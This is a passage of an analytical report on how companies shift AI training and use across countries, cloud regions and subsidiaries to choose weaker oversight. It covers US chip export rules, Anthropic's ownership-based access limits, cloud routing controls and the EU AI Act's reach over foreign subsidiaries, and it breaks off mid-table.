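Moving AI training abroad can take only a few people and some hard drives. Asia Times recounts a 2025 Wall Street Journal report about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, then rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of data center companies in China and Southeast Asia, told the outlet that a Chinese company can send its data abroad, train the model there and bring the model home. His companies profit from this business, but the engineers' trip fits his description.

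By 2026 the deals had become very large. ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud operator, Aolani, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Aolani had previously run about $100 million worth of hardware, and the deal would increase that roughly 25-fold.

A Chinese rule bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so if Alibaba wants to customize a model using a Chinese client's records, it has to do so in China.

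### Why the leases were legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So although a supplier needed a license to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, an operator in Malaysia could let a company in Shanghai use the same chip remotely.

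The export rules also required suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself was. ByteDance could not have a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips without a license, which helps explain why the Chinese companies leased from outsiders. Nvidia did not object to the Aolani deal and called it consistent with the controls.

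An earlier rule might have made these deals much harder. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could have imported the best chips freely. About 120 other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would have needed licenses or special approval. The lowest tier included China and Russia. The rule also took limited steps against remote access, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

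Tan suggests that American officials may have left the gap open partly on purpose, because renting chips keeps Chinese customers paying for American technology and gives the government some view of what they are doing. Leaving the gap open also meant the government could later threaten to close it.

### Did the chip rules cause the move?

Training a model is the same activity in Hangzhou and in Johor, and the increase after April 2025 suggests that companies moved it abroad because of the chip limits. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is a rough comparison because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and kept training at home. But it was also working closely with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, so its chip stock may not be the only reason it stayed.

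Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China. Serving those customers is a good reason to run finished models there, but a weaker reason to train models there.

Chinese companies could also have legally rented chips in the United States. Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because the American government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, they were forum shopping as well as getting chips, since they chose the lawful option that was less closely watched. Tan offers no direct evidence of this motive, and little is known about how much Chinese companies rent in the United States.

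In the payoff model, this is the case where headquarters has no financial reason to intervene. American officials fear that the models will help China's military and intelligence services. Any such harm would fall on other countries, not on ByteDance.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips into China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If they are right, this was not arbitrage, because Megaspeed broke the shipping rule, whereas ByteDance found a way to comply with it.

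### The November 2026 rule

Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, chip licensing depends on the customer's parent company as well as the chip's destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if only the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

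The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. A B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 36,000 units, so it takes only about 330 of these chips to reach the threshold. The table applies the threshold to ByteDance's deal and two others that Tan describes, treating all the chips as B200s.

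| Customer | Supplier | Chips | Approximate multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data center in Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent, a Chinese internet company | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 |

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, also judges the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Tan had suggested reviewing only clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. That review would not have covered INF Tech's chips, because there were enough to adjust such a model but far too few to train one.

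The rule blocks some obvious workarounds. Data centers that share work as a single network count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive also needs a license, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

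A separate part of the rule still depends on the chip's destination and requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to someone else. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are due monthly.

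Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are also exempt. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does a lot of this work. An operator may struggle to tell whether a rented cluster is ranking videos or training a chatbot, and a customer training a chatbot would have a reason to say it was ranking videos. Mislabeling the work this way would be categorical arbitrage, like Uber's claim that its self-driving cars were not autonomous.

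Data centers inside the United States are probably another gap, because the rule applies to exports and the bureau says it targets overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote use of chips both in the United States and overseas. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but was not yet law in mid-November. A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

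It is too early to know how well the new rule works, but companies and lenders reacted quickly. Tencent's president told investors that training of its next models would probably be delayed or disrupted, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centers serving Chinese companies faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. Nobody had reported a canceled deal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that rented chips abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

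Companies that relied on the older opinions may also have a legal problem. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier remote-access deals. Lawyers widely considered these deals lawful at the time, but the government may now dispute that.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic has long barred customers in certain countries, including China. Companies from those countries kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 it changed its terms. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organizations anywhere "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from one of those countries, including those more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies based there.

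Anthropic mainly argues that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff abroad would rather refuse. It also worries about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Both risks are about as high at a Chinese company's office in Singapore as at its headquarters.

The word "indirectly" allows more than one calculation. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a subsidiary in London. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the London subsidiary. Under another method, the Chinese company controls the London subsidiary because each stake in the chain is a majority.

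The methods can also differ in the other direction. For example, the Chinese company might own 40 percent of the London subsidiary directly and 30 percent of an independent holding company that owns another 40 percent of the subsidiary.

| Structure | Multiplying the shares | Following majority control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the subsidiary | 36%, below the limit | Majority at each step, above the limit |
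| 40% directly, plus 30% of a holding company that owns 40% | 40% + 12% = 52%, above the limit | 40%, below the limit |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which method to use, but the London subsidiary in the first case is very likely excluded either way. The 50 percent test is only one example of a broader ban on control from an unsupported region, and the Chinese parent controls the subsidiary even though other investors hold 64 percent of its economic value.

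The second case remains unclear. The Chinese company would need other shareholders' support to control the subsidiary, and whether it has that support depends on facts the announcement doesn't mention, such as voting agreements. It is also unclear how the rule treats a Singapore company owned entirely by one person living in Beijing. No Chinese company owns any of it, but its owner arguably controls it from China.

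At almost the same time, on September 30, 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a similar ownership rule, which extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. China responded to the rule and to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and Commerce suspended the rule in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Anthropic kept its own rule, perhaps because a company doesn't have to consider rare earth supplies when it chooses its customers.

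### Whether the ownership rule has worked

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Anthropic's products through workarounds. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) lists the financial technology company Ant among them. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, adds ByteDance and says the routes included overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic responded by improving its detection and closing accounts. The previous month, it had accused organizations affiliated with Alibaba of a large distillation campaign.

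Ten months after Anthropic announced the rule, some of China's biggest technology companies still had access to Claude. The rule may have reduced their use, however. Nobody has published how many companies stopped using Claude, were turned away by Anthropic or never applied, and news coverage focuses on those that got through.

Before the September 2025 rule, a Chinese company could give its Singapore office access to Claude and argue that it was following the terms. The same arrangement now breaches the contract, and Anthropic can cut off access immediately if it finds out.

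Ownership is hard to check. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but nothing in a login shows who owns the user's employer. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, the provider may know far more about the customer than Anthropic does.

In November 2026 Anthropic updated its policy, again tying access to both location and ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept access. The results may differ because of where these users lived or how they connected. A passport is a poor guide to ownership in any case, since screening by passport would flag a Chinese engineer at a French company in Paris but miss a British engineer at ByteDance.

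In June 2026, the American government briefly made nationality the test for access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, away from them. Anthropic disabled both, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Companies could not have avoided the order by moving work to another subsidiary, but it treated a Canadian researcher in San Francisco the same as a Chinese military laboratory. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

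### Goldman Sachs in Hong Kong

In April 2026, Arámburo, Li and Roantree reported for Reuters that Goldman Sachs bankers in Hong Kong had lost access to Claude that spring. Anthropic's ownership rule does not exclude Goldman, which is American, but the bank had consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly and concluded that employees in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong.

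The bankers had been using Claude through Goldman's internal AI platform, which also offered other companies' models. A limit based on location could therefore be read in two ways. On a loose reading, the customer is a bank in New York, which may pass Claude's answers to any of its employees. On a strict reading, the limit depends on where the person asking the question is, even if the question goes through the bank's own software. Goldman chose the strict reading, so the block covered the internal platform too.

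Applied consistently, this reading also bars a New York banker from using Claude during a week's visit to Hong Kong. Goldman said in February 2026 that it was working with Anthropic on AI agents to automate more of its internal work. If those agents run on Claude, the Hong Kong office may need versions built on another model under this reading.

Goldman did the reverse of arbitrage when it ended an arrangement that let a restricted office use a model the group had bought elsewhere. Its central platform made this much easier, because the bank knows where its employees work and can switch off one model for one office. Anthropic, by contrast, has to work out who its customers are from the outside.

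The work probably continued with other models. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT stayed available on the platform, and Goldman's decision did not affect its contracts with those suppliers. According to Asia Times, neither model is officially available to ordinary consumers in Hong Kong, so the difference seems to come from the suppliers' business contracts or from how the bank interprets them.

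### Who gets through each rule

A rule based on ownership classifies the same people quite differently from one based on location. The table assumes that Anthropic enforced only one of the two rules, and enforced it perfectly.

| Person who wants to use Claude | Ownership rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman banker in Hong Kong | Allowed | Blocked |
| ByteDance engineer in Singapore | Blocked | Allowed |
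| Payroll clerk at a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Sweden | Blocked | Allowed |
| Goldman banker in London who sends the answers to Hong Kong | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic applies both rules, so only the banker in London can use Claude. That banker is doing what the insurer's sister company did in the first example, running the model where it is permitted and sending the results to a place where it is restricted. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover where people use the output, and Goldman would have to enforce it, because Anthropic can't see where an answer goes after it reaches London.

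An ownership rule excludes companies like the Swedish furniture maker, even though its payroll is unlikely to interest any intelligence service. Anthropic's argument about legal pressure applies to every company under Chinese control, however harmless its work. The Commerce rule excludes fewer of these companies because it exempts customers below the threshold and lets larger ones apply for a license. But someone has to assess those applications. Tan notes that the bureau already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips, and that cloud providers would have to do much of the work of checking customers. An AI company that wants to avoid that work may prefer a simple ban.

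### Whether restrictions help rival suppliers

Critics of all these restrictions argue that customers will switch to other AI providers. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), written after the June order, argued that cutting off foreigners would draw attention to China's open models, which anyone can download. Anthropic can't supervise or restrict how a customer uses those models. In Hong Kong, however, Goldman's bankers still had access to models from Google and OpenAI, so those two American companies were the most obvious beneficiaries.

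Data center operators in Southeast Asia might become frustrated by American paperwork and buy chips from China instead. Tan takes this possibility seriously but notes that Chinese suppliers face a severe short-term shortage of AI chips to export. The Chinese government is also promoting domestic chips regardless of what the United States allows. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first.

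Chinese companies have increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but most still preferred Nvidia's for training. When limits tightened in 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance rented Nvidia chips abroad, which needed no license, instead of moving all their training to Chinese chips. If the Commerce Department refuses most applications under the new rule, their next models will be a better test of whether restrictions speed up China's own chip industry.

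## How cloud regions and model hosting change who supervises a model

Goldman Sachs could easily cut off its Hong Kong office's access to Claude because bankers there reached it through the bank's own platform. In other companies, a team may be able to reach the same model through several routes, from different countries and under different contracts, and can sometimes switch between them by changing one line of code. Each route lets different people see what the team is doing or stop it.

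### One request from a claims team

Suppose the insurer's claims team works in Frankfurt and uses Claude through Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from many developers.

The team's program writes a prompt that contains a customer's claim and an instruction to look for signs of fraud. Only the team knows how it will use the answer. If the model flags the claim, a person might review it, or the flag might trigger an automatic refusal. The prompt could be identical in both cases.

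If the insurer has a gateway (an internal server that forwards the company's AI requests), the prompt goes there next. The gateway can read the text, keep a copy, remove names or refuse the request. Without a gateway, the prompt goes straight to AWS.

AWS checks whether the team's account may use the model. The insurer's cloud administrators set those permissions, so they can also block the request. Their activity log shows who called the model and, when AWS routes a request between regions, where it was processed. To record the text of the claim, administrators have to turn on a separate log.

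AWS then runs the model on its own machines, where software may check for abuse. AWS can suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Its staff do not normally read prompts, but AWS keeps all traffic to and from Anthropic's Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and staff may read whatever the software flags.

Anthropic sees none of this, because model makers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. They can still set conditions, as Anthropic did by requiring human review of Fable 5 traffic.

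The answer returns to Frankfurt by the same route. After that, neither AWS nor Anthropic can tell whether the team uses it there or sends it to a sister company abroad.

Who may read a team's prompts can change even if the team changes nothing. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS was doing the review itself and sharing nothing with Anthropic. An insurer that rejected the model in June because of the sharing would have had good reason to reconsider.

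The choice of cloud provider also matters. On Foundry, Microsoft's competing service, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts itself, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn.

### Storage in one country, processing in another

Cloud providers make separate promises about where they store data and where they process it. A company can store its files in Germany while a model in Oregon processes them. All three large American providers let customers choose how widely a request may be routed.

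| Provider | Narrowest choice | Group of regions | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One region | A geography such as the US, EU or Asia-Pacific | Any supported commercial region, about 10% cheaper |
| Microsoft | One region or geography | US, EU or Asia-Pacific "data zone" | Any Azure region, with new models arriving here first |
| Google | One location, though processing may spread across a country or the EU | US or EU | Any Google Cloud location |

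Options that seem to confine processing to a small area can allow it over a wider one. Google Cloud promises only that it will process a request to its Iowa region somewhere in the United States, and in Europe the boundary depends on the model. In May 2026 it gave no guarantee for some other locations, including those in the Middle East. Microsoft's "Standard" type once kept processing in the chosen region. By September 2026, according to the consultancy Timewell, Microsoft's wording allowed processing to move between regions in the same geography. Microsoft's EU zone also includes Norway and Switzerland, and the company may add regions within its EU boundary without notice.

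Worldwide routing is harder still for a lawyer to approve, because the list of countries isn't fixed. Amazon's worldwide list can grow as AWS adds regions, whereas a geographic list never changes, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. Amazon's routing can also reach regions that the customer hasn't enabled in its account, though the customer can see afterwards in Amazon's log where a request went. Google Cloud warned in December 2025 that customers who choose its global endpoint can't control or know which region processes their requests.

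Processing data abroad can also leave a copy there. When AWS has to keep prompts for abuse detection, it stores them in the region that processed the request. If the Frankfurt team ran Fable 5 with worldwide routing, AWS could hold a German customer's claim on another continent for 30 days, even though the insurer had chosen to store its own files in Germany.

Sending requests to a model in another cloud region helps a team avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the model runs, as with a company policy on "AI systems hosted in the EU".

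In the payoff model, moving the claims model to a sister company reduced the unit's payoff by 15. Changing a routing setting costs almost nothing, and with Amazon's discount it saves a little money. The discount also makes a team's motive very hard to prove. A team that spends $200,000 a year on a model would save about $20,000, and its logs would look the same whether it wanted to save money or avoid a European reviewer.

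### A default that moved the work

Microsoft's treatment of Claude in Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, shows how a company's data can start going to another country without anyone at the company choosing to send it. Microsoft promises customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland, that it will store and process their data within this area, which it calls the EU Data Boundary.

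For most of 2026, Claude was outside the boundary. Microsoft sent Copilot requests for Claude to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centers, mainly in the United States, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft therefore left Claude off by default in Europe when it turned the model on for most other commercial customers in January, and the default then changed twice.

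| Date | Default for EU and EFTA customers | Where processing takes place |
|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2026 | Off | Outside the boundary |
| May 4, 2026 | On in Excel and PowerPoint for many customers | Outside the boundary |
| December 9, 2026 (as announced) | On throughout Copilot | Inside the boundary, once Microsoft has moved it |

The May change was more troublesome. It used a new setting, separate from the main switch for Claude. In a notice reposted in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft told customers that this setting would be on unless they changed it, even if the main switch was off. An administrator who had left Claude off in January could therefore find in May that Excel was sending spreadsheet data out of Europe. Microsoft said that it stored no customer data outside the boundary and encrypted all data in transit. In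 its documentation, it confirmed the default only for customers who joined after March 25 and told older ones to check their notices.

On November 5, Microsoft announced that it would bring Claude inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) wrote that the main switch was still off by default in Europe. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the switch on for everyone who had not explicitly disabled it by December 9. It is unclear whether Microsoft planned to move every customer's processing inside the boundary before that date.

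This treats two companies differently even though both considered Claude and decided against it. Microsoft respects the decision of the company that clicked "disable", but gives Claude to the company that did nothing because the switch was already off.

Constantin reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026) that British customers faced the same deadline, but their data would go to the United States because the EU boundary doesn't cover the United Kingdom. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed off everywhere unless an administrator opted in. Anthropic stores the data from those models, and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover that storage.

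The customers were not engaging in arbitrage, because they had not chosen the new location. But a vendor's default can make a new venue available, which a team then uses. For example, an employee whose request to use Claude was still waiting for legal review could have found it already working in Excel.

### Four ways to run a model

The Frankfurt team could also buy Claude directly from Anthropic, ask a sister company to run it, or download a different model and run it in the office.

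| Route | Usage policy | Abuse monitoring | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own service | The maker's | The maker | The maker's, and the company's account records |
| A cloud marketplace such as Bedrock | The cloud provider's, and often the maker's too | Usually the cloud provider | The company's cloud logs |
| A subsidiary's separate cloud account | The same policies, under the subsidiary's contract | The same provider, which contacts the subsidiary | The subsidiary's cloud logs |
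| An open-weight model on the team's machines | The model's license and the company's own rules | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the team keeps |

When a developer offers its model through a cloud provider's marketplace, the provider's staff can enforce the developer's rules. According to Google Cloud, Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google's cloud. But for the most advanced Claude models, authorized Google employees may review flagged prompts, and Google Cloud may suspend customers for serious abuse.

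Marketplaces also differ in the location guarantees they offer. According to InfoQ (2026), in July 2026 European companies could get guarantees for Claude through Amazon or Google that Microsoft's Foundry did not yet offer. An IT architect in cancer care said on LinkedIn that his organization used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed processing in the EU. The team apparently accepted that this requirement determined which model it used.

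A subsidiary's separate cloud account changes supervision inside the group more than outside it. AWS sends questions about suspected abuse to the email address on the account. If that address belongs to a manager at the subsidiary, headquarters may never learn that AWS asked. AWS also decides account by account whether an eligible customer may use a model like Fable 5 without AWS keeping its prompts. Google's logging of prompts for abuse monitoring depends on the customer's contract, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. Two subsidiaries that bought their cloud services separately could therefore send the same prompt to the same model and leave different records.

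Outside monitoring ends completely only when a team runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Microsoft's data protection terms, for example, mostly do not apply to AI software that a customer runs on its own hardware, because Microsoft doesn't control that environment. An open-weight model on a cloud marketplace still runs under the cloud provider's terms, although the provider may monitor it less closely. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models.

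A team that hosts its own model gives up closed models such as Claude, which their makers don't offer for download. That does little to deter self-hosting if a downloadable model is good enough to flag suspicious claims.

Headquarters has a chance to notice when a team hosts one of the largest open-weight models, because these models need expensive servers and the team generally has to ask for a budget to buy or rent them. A small model can run on a good workstation without a budget request, but it will usually be less capable.

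### What administrators can block

The big cloud providers let a company set rules for all its accounts at once. These rules are stronger than a written policy because they block requests that break them. Each has gaps, though, some of them easy to miss.

The most obvious tool is a region limit, which lets an AWS administrator block every account in the organization from using regions outside a list. But according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, routing within a geography fails if the list omits any region to which AWS might send the request. An insurer that permits only Frankfurt must therefore give up EU-wide routing or allow every other region that EU-wide routing uses. AWS suggests also restricting which routing profiles a team may use, so that allowing those regions does not permit every kind of routing. Nocaj and Rollwagen, who work at Amazon, describe how to do this while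 keeping central controls and logs.

On Azure, an administrator can block a type of deployment, such as the standard worldwide one. Microsoft's sample rule names only one type, so the administrator has to add the other worldwide types separately. A larger gap may be "instant access", a preview feature that lets a developer call a model by name without creating a deployment. Microsoft may process these requests in any region, and a rule that checks deployments would seem not to apply to them. Google's equivalent lets administrators block a service's worldwide address by name, as Google Cloud's *Restrict endpoint usage* explains.

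Region limits control where the computation happens. They can't show what it is for, or where people use the result.

An approved-model list stops teams from using a model that nobody has tested. On Google's cloud, all models are available until an administrator restricts them, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*. The administrator can list either the permitted models or the forbidden ones. Listing the forbidden ones is a poor choice when new models appear every few weeks, because each new model is allowed until someone adds it to the list.

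In Google's cloud, a ban set higher up in the organization normally overrides a project's own permission. But a project's policy can also be set to override everything above it, so headquarters has to control who may edit project policies. The list of approved models doesn't cover models that a team has registered itself, which could include an open-weight model the list was meant to block. It also doesn't distinguish between using an approved model to summarize letters and using it to refuse claims.

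Headquarters needs a separate, organization-wide rule about which data retention settings anyone may choose. On Bedrock, an administrator can set an account to keep no prompts, which also blocks Fable 5. That setting applies only in the region where the administrator made it, and a project's setting overrides the account's. If headquarters chooses "none" for Frankfurt but has no such rule, a developer with the right permissions could create a project there that accepts review by AWS, and Fable 5 would become available to that project. Google has a similar weak point, since a user with the right permission can accept the extra terms for its most advanced models on the company's behalf.

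A shared gateway can apply the same checks to a request from Frankfurt and one from Singapore, and it's the only one of these controls that routinely inspects the text. It can detect customers' names or medical details, but it often can't determine how much a decision depends on the answer. It also covers only the traffic that teams send through it. A developer with a key for direct access to a model maker's service can bypass the gateway unless the company's network blocks the connection.

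Central logs help headquarters find a move after it happens. AWS logs routed requests in the region where they started, so an administrator doesn't have to search every possible destination. The logs are much more useful when each account is labeled with the name of an approved project, because an administrator can then see that a project refused in Frankfurt has appeared in Singapore. The logs don't cover models that run on a workstation.

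Organization-wide settings apply only to accounts that belong to the organization. A subsidiary that opens its own account with a company credit card starts with none of them. Controlling who may open accounts is therefore the first priority. Technical staff can't enforce this alone because they can't monitor accounts they don't know about, but the finance department can look for cloud and AI suppliers on invoices and card statements. This check will miss free services and anything employees pay for themselves.

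### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Employees also use AI tools that their employers never approved. This practice, known as shadow AI, seems to be common. For the *2024 Work Trend Index*, Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Some of their employers may not have objected, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI tools that employers can approve instead.

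IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach. One in five had a breach involving shadow AI, but the share among companies in general is probably lower because the sample excludes those without a breach. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it.

Neither figure measures regulatory arbitrage, because employees who use unapproved tools avoid review instead of choosing a weaker reviewer. A survey could get closer to measuring arbitrage by asking whether anyone had refused or delayed the use of a tool before it went ahead elsewhere.

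The two problems may be connected, however. If headquarters blocks access to the sister company's account but keeps its own review slow, some employees will probably use their phones instead, where the company has no logs.

### Cloud providers as intermediary regulators

Some researchers have proposed giving cloud providers a formal supervisory role, since they already handle so many requests. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that these providers should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They compared this role with that of banks, which must check customers' identities and help stop money laundering.

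They thought billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power it had used. A provider could not check what data the customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Microsoft met a similar limit when it tried to find out how the Israeli military was using Azure.

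The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export controls have revived part of the idea, because the November 2026 chip rule gives data center operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers.

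Cloud providers have also taken on supervision through private contracts. AWS reviews flagged Fable 5 traffic because Anthropic requires human review, and it refuses requests from accounts that have not agreed to this review. Heim and colleagues described similar verification and enforcement, but they focused on customers who use enormous amounts of computing power and excluded services that offer ready-made models.

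They also warned that AI work would migrate to countries with weaker oversight unless governments adopted such a scheme together. The same could happen inside the insurer, and its cloud provider might have the data to notice. If the German company and its sister company both use AWS, AWS's billing records would show use of a model falling in one account and rising in the other. But AWS has no obvious duty to compare them, and companies move work between accounts for many ordinary reasons. Headquarters could compare the accounts itself if it required both companies to keep them within the group's organization.

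## What AI laws reach: foreign subsidiaries, internal use and the choice of regulator

A company's logs can show that a use has moved to another country, but by then the work may be under a weaker law. Lawmakers can address this by writing a law that still applies after the move. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent attempt to do this for AI. It can cover systems that run entirely outside Europe, but it lets companies decide, at least at first, whether many of those systems count as high-risk.

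### When the AI Act covers a foreign subsidiary

The act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists in Article 2(1) whom the act covers. Three situations matter most to a corporate group:

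- A provider puts a system on the EU market or into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
- A deployer is established or located in the EU.
- A provider or deployer is outside the EU, but someone uses the system's output in the EU.

The third rule is meant to stop companies from escaping the act by sending work abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the act's preamble, gives the example of an EU company that hires a foreign company to run a high-risk AI system on data from the EU and send back the results. The act applies even though nobody has sold or run the system in Europe.

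The insurer made this arrangement with its sister company in the first example. Whether the act applies depends on where people use the output, so moving the servers or changing the contract makes no difference. But flagging suspicious insurance claims is probably not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the sister company might be covered by the act and still have few duties.

The preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2(1) requires only that the output is used there. If a report written for Indian managers is later used in Munich, the law could apply under the article but not under the preamble. Courts normally give more weight to the article.

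### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed the act's heaviest duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cobalt notes that the delay did not cover the transparency duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions | February 2025 |
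| Rules for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

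The delay gives companies a reason to put high-risk systems into service before the deadline, because those systems are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble of the July regulation, once one copy of a system is lawfully in service, later copies of the same type and model get the same exemption.

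A group could therefore give a hiring tool to one European subsidiary in November 2027 and to ten more in 2028, apparently without meeting the high-risk requirements at any of them. It would have to avoid significant design changes, which is difficult with software that changes every few weeks. It is still unclear how big a change must be to count as significant.

### An Indian subsidiary ranks job applicants

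Suppose a German engineering group has a subsidiary in Bangalore that handles recruitment. The subsidiary buys software for ranking applicants from an Indian vendor. It first uses the software for a job in Munich and sends the top 20 names to managers there. Then it uses the same software to fill a vacancy of its own in Bangalore.

Under the act, the vendor is the provider and the subsidiary is the deployer. The act covers the subsidiary's work on the Munich job because managers in Germany use the ranking. According to the European Commission's draft examples for recruitment, ranking applicants is a high-risk use even when recruiters can overrule the software. From December 2027, the subsidiary would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs, among other duties.

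The act does not apply to the Bangalore job because the output stays in India. The result changes if the group divides the work differently.

| Who runs the ranking | Where the job is | Who uses the ranking | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
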